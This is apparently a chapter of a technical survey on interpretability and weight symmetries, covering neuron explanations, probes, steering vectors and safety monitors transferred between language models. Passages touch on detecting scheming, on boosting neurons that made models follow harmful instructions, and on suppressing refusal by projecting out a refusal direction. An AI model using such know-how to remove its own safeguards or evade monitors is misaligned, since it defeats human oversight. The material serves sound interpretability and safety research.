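The sampling error could be much larger. A few long directions can contain almost all of the volume, and random directions nearly always miss them. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the plain version of their estimator usually gives a volume that is too low by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve it by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how accurate the result is. Expressed as a description length, the estimate for Pythia is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. Either the volume estimate is still far too low, or the trained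 weights are so much larger than typical initial ones that they are very improbable under the Gaussian.

This error matters less when comparing networks if it affects both similarly. Scherlis and Belrose trained an ordinary and a poisoned image classifier on CIFAR-10. The poisoned one ended with the smaller volume, with or without the improved sampling. It had the larger volume until around step 30,000, when its performance on new data also fell behind. This fits the hypothesis that networks generalize because simple functions occupy more of parameter space and training picks low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict form, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false.

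They hope that such estimates will eventually help to detect scheming. To settle the counting argument, however, a researcher would need to compare the total probability of all high-reward schemers with that of all other high-reward models. The method measures only the neighbourhood of one trained network at a time. The initialization distribution may also be the wrong starting point, because developers shape much of a language model's behaviour in later training stages that begin from pretrained weights. When training starts from those weights, the probability of a schemer depends on the volume of different regions, which of them the optimizer can reach, and how strongly it favours them.

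## Explanations in terms of single neurons

Many explanations of trained networks give one neuron a role, such as detecting table lamps in photographs. An explanation of this kind can involve three claims:

- Response: the neuron is highly active when the input has a certain property.
- Comparison: neurons match human concepts better than other directions do, where a direction is any weighted sum of a layer's neurons.
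- Computation: the network uses the neuron as a working part, so removing it has a definite effect on the output.

These claims need different evidence, and they don't all survive the same changes to the weights.

### What the nonlinearity protects

Suppose a layer applies a nonlinearity σ to each entry of a vector z, and we mix the entries beforehand with an invertible matrix A. The next layer can undo the mixing only if some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, because its weights can then absorb B⁻¹. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices A allow this. For the sigmoid, only permutations do. For ReLU, a short argument shows why only permutations and positive rescalings do:

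1. If no entry of z is positive, ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(Az) must be zero too. A therefore has no negative entries.
2. If z is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, the left side is column j of A and the right side is column j of B. So B = A.
3. Suppose a row of A had two positive entries, p in column j and q in column k. Let z be 1 in position j, −1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. In that row, the right side is p but the left side is only max(0, p − q), which is a contradiction.

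Each row of A therefore has exactly one positive entry, and since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns.

A claim about a neuron's response is covariant under these symmetries, because they can change only the neuron's index and the unit of its activation. A SwiGLU neuron can also be rescaled by a negative factor, so the sign of its response is also a convention.

Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse for ReLU. Any finite set of rays that all these symmetries preserve must lie along the neuron axes, up to sign. The axes are thus part of the architecture. Researchers call them a privileged basis, a term for coordinate axes that the architecture or training process treats differently from other directions.

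A claim about a single coordinate of the residual stream may not survive a change of parameterization. No nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so suitable changes to the weights can rotate the whole stream without changing the outputs. Suppose coordinate 7 of a 1,280-dimensional stream holds a sentiment score. After a random rotation, each coordinate typically contains about 1/√1280, or 2.8%, of that score, so no single coordinate tracks sentiment any more. We can restate the claim about coordinate 7 as a claim about a direction in the rotated stream, but only if we know the rotation.

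### Well-defined axes and mixed neurons

A privileged basis gives us a reason to examine particular axes, but it doesn't guarantee that each axis has a simple meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a common explanation, that networks spread features over several neurons. In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has orthogonal directions, so the features have to overlap.

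Two neurons can encode three features in this way. Suppose faces give the activations (1, 0), wheels give (0, 1) and printed text gives (1, 1). The next layer can detect faces with ReLU(n₁ − n₂), wheels with ReLU(n₂ − n₁) and text with ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1). When a face and a wheel appear together, the network wrongly detects text. If that rarely happens, encoding the third feature causes few errors. Each neuron responds to two unrelated things even though both axes are privileged.

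### Rotation experiments

Whether neurons are more interpretable than other directions is an empirical question. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues concluded in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that neurons are not. They collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons, and did the same for random directions, in a network trained on MNIST and in AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet. The top images for a random direction seemed to share features, such as a particular pen stroke, just as those for a single neuron did. But the researchers judged this by eye, without a score, and acknowledged that the top images don't explain how a direction responds to the rest of the data.

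Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection with a score. Their image collection has labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit (a neuron applied at every position in the image), they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the intersection of these places with the concept's labeled regions was more than 4% of their union. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect. Reordering or positively rescaling the units can't change this score, because each threshold comes from the unit's own activations.

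In the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, the method detected 80% fewer concepts after a random rotation of the activations. Partial rotations reduced the number by less. The rotation removes no information, since the rest of the network can rotate the activations back and compute the same output. In an extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rotation also reduced interpretability in both networks tested. Scores over a whole dataset are better evidence than a visual check of the top images, so these results outweigh the earlier one.

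Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the nonlinearity causes this advantage. They compared three image classifiers: a standard 50-layer residual network, the same network without the ReLU on the output of each residual block, and ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity there. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the standard network, did not affect it in the modified network, and increased it in ConvNeXt. This fits the theory, although the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so there were fewer to lose.

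Even where neurons score higher than random directions, other directions can score higher than neurons. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, clustered the activations of an early layer in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and used the cluster centres as directions. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were. The 256 cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons. This score again depends only on the top images, and the similarity measure it uses agreed only moderately with human judgements.

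These experiments rotate activations after the nonlinearity, where the next layer can undo the rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, instead rotated the inputs to the nonlinearity, which tests whether the computation depends on the axes. In a small convolutional network that had reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, they rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained the rest, then did the same for each later layer in turn. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, and it rose more for later layers. The axes therefore matter to the computation, but this doesn't show that each neuron has a distinct function.

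Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random starting weights. They paired the neurons of two networks so that the paired activations varied together as closely as possible. The match did not improve even when they made the networks 32 times wider, and at most widths two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. An explanation of a neuron in one network therefore may not have a counterpart in another, even with the same architecture and training data. Giving both networks the same frozen early blocks made the match much closer.

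In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared an MLP's neurons, which are the coordinates before its output matrix, with the coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. They looked for small sets of either that account for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which is as sparse as a circuit of sparse autoencoder features.

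Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because their basis is privileged. This is plausible, but they did not test it by rotating the neuron activations. The two sets of coordinates also differ in location, since the highest-scoring output coordinates are mostly in the last two layers, while the neurons are spread over the network's whole depth. Their evidence on one neuron is more direct. For most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

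### Special axes in the residual stream

Some residual-stream coordinates in trained transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other, even though nothing in the architecture singles out a coordinate. Large features should therefore be spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had values beyond ±6.

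If features point in random directions, the entries of an activation vector should look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Distributions with heavier tails have higher kurtosis. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but randomly rotating the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two explanations. LayerNorm treats the axes differently from other directions, but replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike left the tails at least as heavy. Rounding errors also depend on the axes, but rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these models performed as well as the original. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails disappeared from the stream but remained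 in the coordinates that the layers computed in. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails almost vanished from those coordinates too.

This left the optimizer, Adam, as the main suspected cause. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by about the learning rate η. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Adam's first step is then about (η, η), ignoring the minus sign. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again steps by (η, η), but in the original coordinates this step is (1.41η, 0). Plain gradient descent takes the same step in both cases. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs does not affect Adam's path, but rotations generally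 do.

Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-weight transformer on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, until both runs reached the same loss. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This is strong evidence that Adam was the cause in that model. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, which was practical only because the model was small.

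The special axes are therefore real, but they come from training. The function doesn't determine them, since a rotated copy of the model gives the same outputs without them. We also learn little about other models from their positions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual streams of separately trained transformers with the same architecture differ, to a first approximation, by a uniformly random rotation.

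### Splitting a neuron

Even the axes of ReLU neurons don't protect the claim that one neuron has a definite effect on the output. Consider a single neuron with an output weight of 2:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) = 1 · ReLU(x) + 1 · ReLU(x)

The right-hand side uses two copies of the neuron, each with an output weight of 1. For x = 3, both networks output 6. Removing the neuron from the first network reduces the output to 0, but removing one copy from the second reduces it only to 3. If we measure a neuron's importance by how much the output falls when we remove it, splitting the neuron halves its importance without changing the function.

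*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) describes the general rule for splitting a neuron without changing the network's output. Each copy keeps the original incoming weights, and the copies' outgoing weights add up to the original ones. This works for every nonlinearity. The outgoing weights can be very unequal and can even have opposite signs. If they are 5 and −3, removing the first copy changes the output at x = 3 from 6 to −9, while removing the second raises it to 15. The effect of removing one neuron can therefore have any size and either sign.

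Splitting a neuron changes the architecture, so it is normally a rewriting rather than a symmetry. But the same problem arises within one architecture if a layer already has two neurons with the same incoming weights. Output weights of (2, 0) and (1, 1) then give the same function, but removing the first neuron eliminates all of the pair's effect in the first case and half of it in the second.

The response claim survives, since each copy responds to the same inputs as the original. The combined effect also survives, because removing all the copies together always reduces the output to 0. So a claim about a group of neurons with the same activations can be invariant even when a claim about any one of them isn't.

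### Neurons for hallucination and safety

Recent studies claim that small sets of neurons account for important behaviours. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. They measured each neuron's contribution as the size of the vector it writes, relative to the layer's total output. They then trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets most of them to zero. In six language models, the selected neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, these neurons predicted hallucination on trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons.

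Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant: they accepted more false premises, gave in more often when a user disagreed and followed more harmful instructions.

Studies of safety make similar claims. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safety behaviour. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) defines safety neurons by how far each neuron's output vector points along a "refusal direction" in the residual stream.

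| Claim | Reordering | Rescaling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron contributions predict hallucination | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A sparse classifier selects these neurons | Survives, with new indices | Survives for contributions, but not for raw activations | Can fail |
| Changing these neurons changes behaviour | Survives, with new indices | Survives | Survives if we change all the copies |
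| This neuron writes strongly along the refusal direction | Survives, with a new index | Survives | Only the sum over copies survives |
| A given percentage of neurons carries the behaviour | Survives | Survives | Fails |

Rescaling has little effect on these claims because it doesn't change the vector that a neuron writes. Splitting undermines them more. If we split a neuron into ten equal copies, each contributes a tenth as much. The classifier then needs ten times the total weight to get the same signal from them, which incurs ten times the penalty. It may drop the copies and select a different neuron with similar activations.

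Percentages are even easier to change. Suppose 10 of 10,000 neurons, or 0.1%, carry a behaviour. Splitting each of those 10 into ten copies raises the share to about 1%, while splitting each of the other neurons into ten instead lowers it to about 0.01%.

Neurons can also substitute for each other when they are strongly correlated but not exact copies. Cavus and colleagues tested for this when they repeated the hallucination study on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The neurons selected in Gemma still predicted hallucinations, scoring 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected.

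The selection was also unstable. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on resampled data, two selections had on average only 45% to 69% of their combined neurons in common. With an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons stayed among the top-ranked ones. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a few neurons are enough to predict hallucination, but not the claim that the signal is located in those particular neurons.

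The causal evidence is weaker in this replication. Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and in the medical model it lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues report that random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce these effects. But doubling the activations also lowered accuracy slightly in both models. If the neurons controlled hallucination, we might expect switching them off and doubling their activations to move accuracy in opposite directions. The replication measured accuracy, not compliance, so it doesn't refute the earlier intervention results. Cavus and colleagues also propose intervening on neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones as a stricter control, but they have not yet done this.

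Training can change how much a model's safety behaviour depends on a small set of neurons. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that made this behaviour more redundant. In four models, when the researchers switched off the supposed safety neurons, safety behaviour held up much better after fine-tuning than before. Switching them off also reduced accuracy on harmless tasks more than it had before fine-tuning.

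## Directions, probes and similarity between representations

When no single neuron stands for a concept, researchers often look for a direction in activation space that does. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent high-level concepts as such directions. A linear probe reads a property from an activation vector h by computing a score w · h with trained weights w. Steering adds a vector v to h to change the model's behaviour. A common choice for v is the mean activation on inputs with the property minus the mean on inputs without it. Both w and v have the same length as h, and papers often call either one "the direction" of a concept. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is several related claims that survive different changes of representation.

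### The readout theorem

A language model multiplies its final hidden state h by a readout matrix W, which gives one score, or logit, for each token. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves how far these scores determine h. Suppose a second model has hidden states h* and readout matrix W*, and that on some set of inputs:

- the two models give equal scores, so Wh = W*h* for every input
- the first model's hidden states span all d dimensions
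- both readout matrices have rank d.

Then exactly one invertible matrix A satisfies h* = Ah for every input, and W* = WA⁻¹. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose d linearly independent rows of W and stack them into a square matrix W_d. Stack the same rows of W* into W*_d.
2. The rows of W*_d are also independent. If some combination of them were zero, the same combination of the rows of W_d would give a score of zero on every input. That can't happen, because the hidden states span the space.
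3. Both matrices are therefore invertible, and W_d h = W*_d h* gives h* = (W*_d)⁻¹W_d h, with the same matrix for every input.

Softmax outputs depend only on differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every readout vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The hidden states still differ only by a linear map if the differences between readout vectors span the space. If the readout has biases, the hidden states can also shift, giving h* = Ah + b. In an approximate version of the theorem, if the logits differ by ε in root mean square, a linear map aligns the hidden states to within ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the second readout matrix. With σ = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 in the logits allows a mismatch of up to 0.1 in the hidden states.

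The assumptions are fairly mild for a language model, which has many more tokens than hidden dimensions. But they imply that the two models have the same width, because the rank of the table of scores equals the width. The theorem also covers only the final hidden state. Earlier layers feed into nonlinear computations, so their activations need not be linearly related even when the two models have equal outputs.

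Without a linear readout, a model's hidden states need not encode its answer linearly. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear readout with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. When the answer was linearly readable, training had happened to find a solution with that structure.

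### Steering vectors and probes under a change of basis

Now suppose we replace every activation h with Ah and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so v becomes Av. A probe has to keep its score, so w becomes A⁻ᵀw, the transposed inverse of A applied to w. The scores then agree because (A⁻ᵀw) · (Ah) = w · h. Here are the results for A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second coordinate to the first:

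| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Steering vector v | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Steering vector u | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe w | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Score w · h | 2 | 2 |
| Change in the score from adding u | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine between v and u | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cosine between w and v | 1 | 0.71 |
| Length of u | 1 | 1.41 |

The vectors are covariant, while the probe's score and the effect of steering on that score are invariant. Cosines and lengths are coordinate-dependent unless we also transform the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. After the change, w and v are 45 degrees apart. It seemed natural to call the probe direction the steering direction because w and v were the same list of numbers in the original coordinates.

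Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for turning probes into steering vectors that stays consistent under every invertible map is the one that always gives zero. Two changes of coordinates show why. Suppose a rule turns the probe (1, 0) into the steering vector (p, q). If we double the second coordinate of every activation, the probe stays (1, 0), so the rule still gives (p, q). But the steering vector should become (p, 2q), so q = 0. If we instead add the first coordinate to the second, the probe again stays (1, 0), but the steering vector should become (p, p + q), so p = 0. An inner product makes a conversion possible, but that conversion is consistent only under rotations and reflections, or also under uniform scaling if only the direction of the steering vector matters.

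The usual way to remove a direction v from an activation h also requires an inner product, because it subtracts the perpendicular projection of h onto v. In the example, removing u = (0, 1) from h = (2, 1) leaves (2, 0), which A maps to (2, 0). If we change coordinates first, we remove (1, 1) from (3, 1) and get (1, −1) instead. The projection I − vwᵀ, where w is a probe with w · v = 1, avoids this problem because it becomes A(I − vwᵀ)A⁻¹, which is the same operation in the new coordinates. With v = u and w = (0, 1), it gives (2, 0) both ways. This method requires us to choose a probe as well as a vector, and the choice of probe determines which part of the activation counts as unrelated to the concept.

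*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses one difference of means both to induce refusal and to suppress it. The researchers induce refusal by adding this vector to the activations at its full length, and suppress it by normalizing the vector and projecting it out. Yao and colleagues accept both interventions but object to concluding from them together that there is a single refusal direction. Adding the vector depends on its length, while projecting it out depends only on the line it spans, so the two results together support that conclusion only if we assume a particular geometry.

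Saurez and colleagues make the same assumption when they argue that features read through a linear interface must lie along fixed directions. The interface determines only a probe w. They then take a word's own hidden state as the direction of its concept, so the hidden state of "France" would give the direction for texts that only mention Paris. Turning the probe into an activation vector this way requires an inner product. As evidence, they report that in 91.5% of attention heads, the hidden state of a country's name had a higher cosine similarity with texts about that country than with texts about others. This is a real regularity of the model in its stored coordinates, but their theorem doesn't explain it.

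### Where angles are invariant

These objections apply to a layer only if the maps in question are possible there. In the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, once the scale weights are absorbed, the known symmetries are rotations. Multiplying everything that writes to the stream by the same constant also leaves the network's function unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny correction term in the normalization. Rotation and scaling both preserve the cosine between two steering vectors in the stream, although the general maps of the readout theorem can change it.

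Lengths in the residual stream depend on the parameterization, which affects how researchers report steering strength. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, Contrastive Activation Addition normalizes its vectors across behaviours but not across layers, while Activation Addition doesn't normalize them. A coefficient of 5 therefore produces different displacements in the two methods. Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making answers more truthful, multiplies a normalized direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so rescaling the stream changes the displacement by the same factor.

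Angles between hidden states become less reliable just after the final normalization. Doubling one of the normalization's scale weights and halving the matching column of the readout matrix does not change the model's predictions, as long as the model does not reuse that matrix for its input embeddings. But it doubles one coordinate of the final hidden states, which changes the cosines between these states.

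Cosine similarities are even less reliable inside an attention head. KeyDiff (2025) saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Suppose a head with rotary positions has the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), whose cosine is 0. If we triple the first coordinate pair in all keys and divide it by three in all queries, every attention score stays the same, but the cosine rises to 0.8. As Yao and colleagues point out, KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function. This doesn't contradict KeyDiff's good results on actual models, but it shows that the function alone doesn't determine the geometry of the keys.

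Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one particular set of trained weights are facts about that model, but they add that anyone who generalizes from those angles has to show that they are stable across random seeds and training runs.

### Choosing an inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose an inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. Their causal inner product makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. One example, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates, is

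⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where γ and γ′ are readout vectors, or differences between them, and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the readout vectors over the vocabulary. The softmax leaves these vectors free up to an invertible map and a shift, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The formula gives the same value whichever map we choose. Suppose the covariance is the identity, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. If A from the table acts on the readout vectors, they become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the inverse covariance becomes [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The inner product is still 0.

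This also gives a way to turn probes into steering vectors. The difference between two readout vectors acts as a probe on the final hidden state, and multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a steering vector that transforms correctly. Multiplying the probe by the covariance Σ of the hidden states also gives a steering vector that transforms correctly, but the two results can differ. If the readout covariance is the identity and Σ is diag(4, 1), the first rule turns the probe (1, 1) into (1, 1) and the second turns it into (4, 1). As with the metrics for flatness, invariance alone doesn't determine which rule to use, so we need evidence about which one steers better.

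We would expect a small cosine between two concepts even if the inner product captured nothing about their meaning, so orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report that the predicted orthogonal relationships appear almost everywhere, "even at places they should not". Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Dividing by the covariance also evens out the spread of the readout vectors, which makes unrelated directions look more like random ones.

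*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) instead measures the distance between two hidden states by the KL divergence between their predicted distributions, which doesn't depend on the choice of hidden coordinates. In the resulting geometry, each state has a second set of coordinates, the gradient of the log of the softmax denominator, and steering can follow straight lines in either set. The paper reports better control and stability than with Euclidean steering. Its results apply directly only to representations that feed into a softmax.

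### Cosine similarity of embeddings

Search and recommendation systems often compare learned vectors by their cosine. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a linear recommender that predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all predictions the same but changes the cosines between items.

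The penalty determines whether training removes this freedom. If it applies to the product of the user and item matrices, every rescaling is equally good. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique up to rotation, which preserves cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this solution gives the most meaningful similarities. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, reasonable choices of scale gave very different patterns of similarity between items.

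Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training objective is at fault. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling would break that constraint, so the cosines have definite values. Normalizing the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already changed their directions.

The proof of this claim has a gap. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both items still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5, and the user vectors can compensate for the change. Such cases are unusual because each additional item adds an equation that the scale factors have to satisfy, and with many varied items only trivial rescalings remain. So Bouhsine's advice is sound for most real collections. Following it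 makes the cosine well defined, but one still has to test whether the cosine tracks similarity in meaning.

### Probe families that keep their form

A family of probes is stable under a change of coordinates if the change turns every probe in the family into a member of the same family. Linear probes with a bias are stable under every invertible linear map plus a shift. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* shows that if a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions is stable under all these maps, it consists of either all polynomials up to some fixed degree or the zero function alone.

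In one dimension, a finite-dimensional family of functions that is closed under rescaling and shifting x can't contain exponentials such as eˣ. Rescaling x would add e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, which are linearly independent, so no finite-dimensional space can hold them all. The family can contain x², because shifting x only adds terms of lower degree, as in (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1.

The condition is stronger than a limit on the probe's size. A neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width can also absorb any change of coordinates into its first-layer weights. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because the sum of two may need twice as many neurons, so the family isn't a linear space. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to use polynomial probes, but it doesn't show that every stable alternative is too powerful.

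Some properties need a higher-degree probe. A linear probe did no better than chance (50.1% accuracy) at telling whether two hidden binary features were equal, while a quadratic probe was always right. A more realistic test was to detect whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on the product of two features. The researchers ran 30 linear probes on each word and trained a second classifier on the 60 scores. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

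| Model | Linear classifier | Full quadratic | One product of two linear scores, plus linear terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The low-rank quadratic beat the linear classifier by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points. The full quadratic did worse because it overfitted. Low rank survives a change of basis, whereas sparsity of the coefficients does not. The researchers chose agreement because it requires a product, so the gain doesn't show that linear probes usually miss this much. A linear probe matched a full quadratic at detecting whether a single word is singular or plural, with 91.9% balanced accuracy against 91.7% on the 70M model.

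Even if the family of probes is stable, training may not find the corresponding probe. Most probes are trained with an L2 penalty on their weights, and this penalty depends on the coordinates. Suppose we fit a single weight w by minimizing (1 − wh)² + w² for one example with target 1. If h = 1, the best weight is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.5. If we store the same activation as h = 10, the prediction is 0.99, because a larger activation needs a smaller weight, which is penalized less. Yao and colleagues note that only rotations and reflections are harmless under this penalty.

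With enough data, a change of basis can have little effect on a probe's performance. The researchers retrained several probes on Pythia 70M activations after each of 20 random changes of basis. The standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.0008 for linear probes and 0.0040 for full quadratics, but 0.19 for a small neural network. Ordinary linear probes were nearly invariant in practice. The neural network's results depended heavily on the basis, even though an unpenalized version could have compensated for the change.

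### Moving monitors between models

If a linear map relates two models' activations, a developer could train a safety monitor on one model and use it on another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tests this with 11 probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B for properties such as toxicity and jailbreaking. The method discards directions that affect none of the probes' scores and keeps the remaining subspace. It then runs both models on the same unlabelled texts and fits a linear map from the target model's activations to that subspace.

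| Property | Qwen-7B, where trained | Mistral-7B, after transfer | Untrained network, after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

These AUROC values are good evidence that some of the same properties are linearly readable in both models. The readout theorem doesn't predict this result, because the two models have different outputs and widths and the activations come from three quarters of the way through each network. The result for jailbreaking is too weak for a safety monitor. A classifier trained on labelled examples using only word frequencies scored 0.981 on the same test. For sentiment, where word order and negation matter more, the transferred probe scored 0.972 and the word-frequency classifier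 scored 0.834.

The transferred monitors also had some effect on behaviour. The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 461 prompts and kept the one the monitors rated best. On harmful prompts, this reduced the share of answers that complied from 73.8% to 58.4% for Mistral, and from 39.5% to 19.8% for a smaller Qwen model. On harmless prompts, 5% to 6% of the selected answers were refusals.

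The paper argues for its restricted map over one fitted on the full activations because the restricted map gives a warning when a new probe falls outside what the original probes cover. For a privacy probe that was not among the originals, only 1.4% of the direction lay in the retained subspace. The probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.677 with the restricted map and 0.929 with the full one. The paper describes such cases as coverage failures that the full map can hide, but the full map's monitor worked well when checked against the labels. The restricted map gives a developer without labels a reason for caution, but it is less accurate.

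### Similarity scores

To compare whole layers, researchers run two networks on the same inputs and compute a score. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of the activations in each network that correlate as strongly as possible. Representational similarity analysis starts with a table of how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, and then correlates the two tables. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a normalized version of this comparison. If X and Y hold the centred activations with one row per input, linear CKA is

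CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the root of the summed squares of the entries.

| Score | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores every invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CCA after dropping low-variance directions (SVCCA) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correlated similarity tables | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement between nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No |
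| Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation | Yes | No | No |

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) describes SVCCA as invariant to all invertible linear maps. Yao and colleagues correct this, noting that SVCCA's first step keeps the directions with the most variance, and a linear map can change which directions those are.

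Whether two representations count as similar can depend on the similarity score. Suppose one network represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and another uses the same representations but with the first coordinate multiplied by ten. CCA gives a similarity of 1, but CKA gives 0.71. The two networks can still compute the same function, because the second network's next layer can divide that coordinate by ten.

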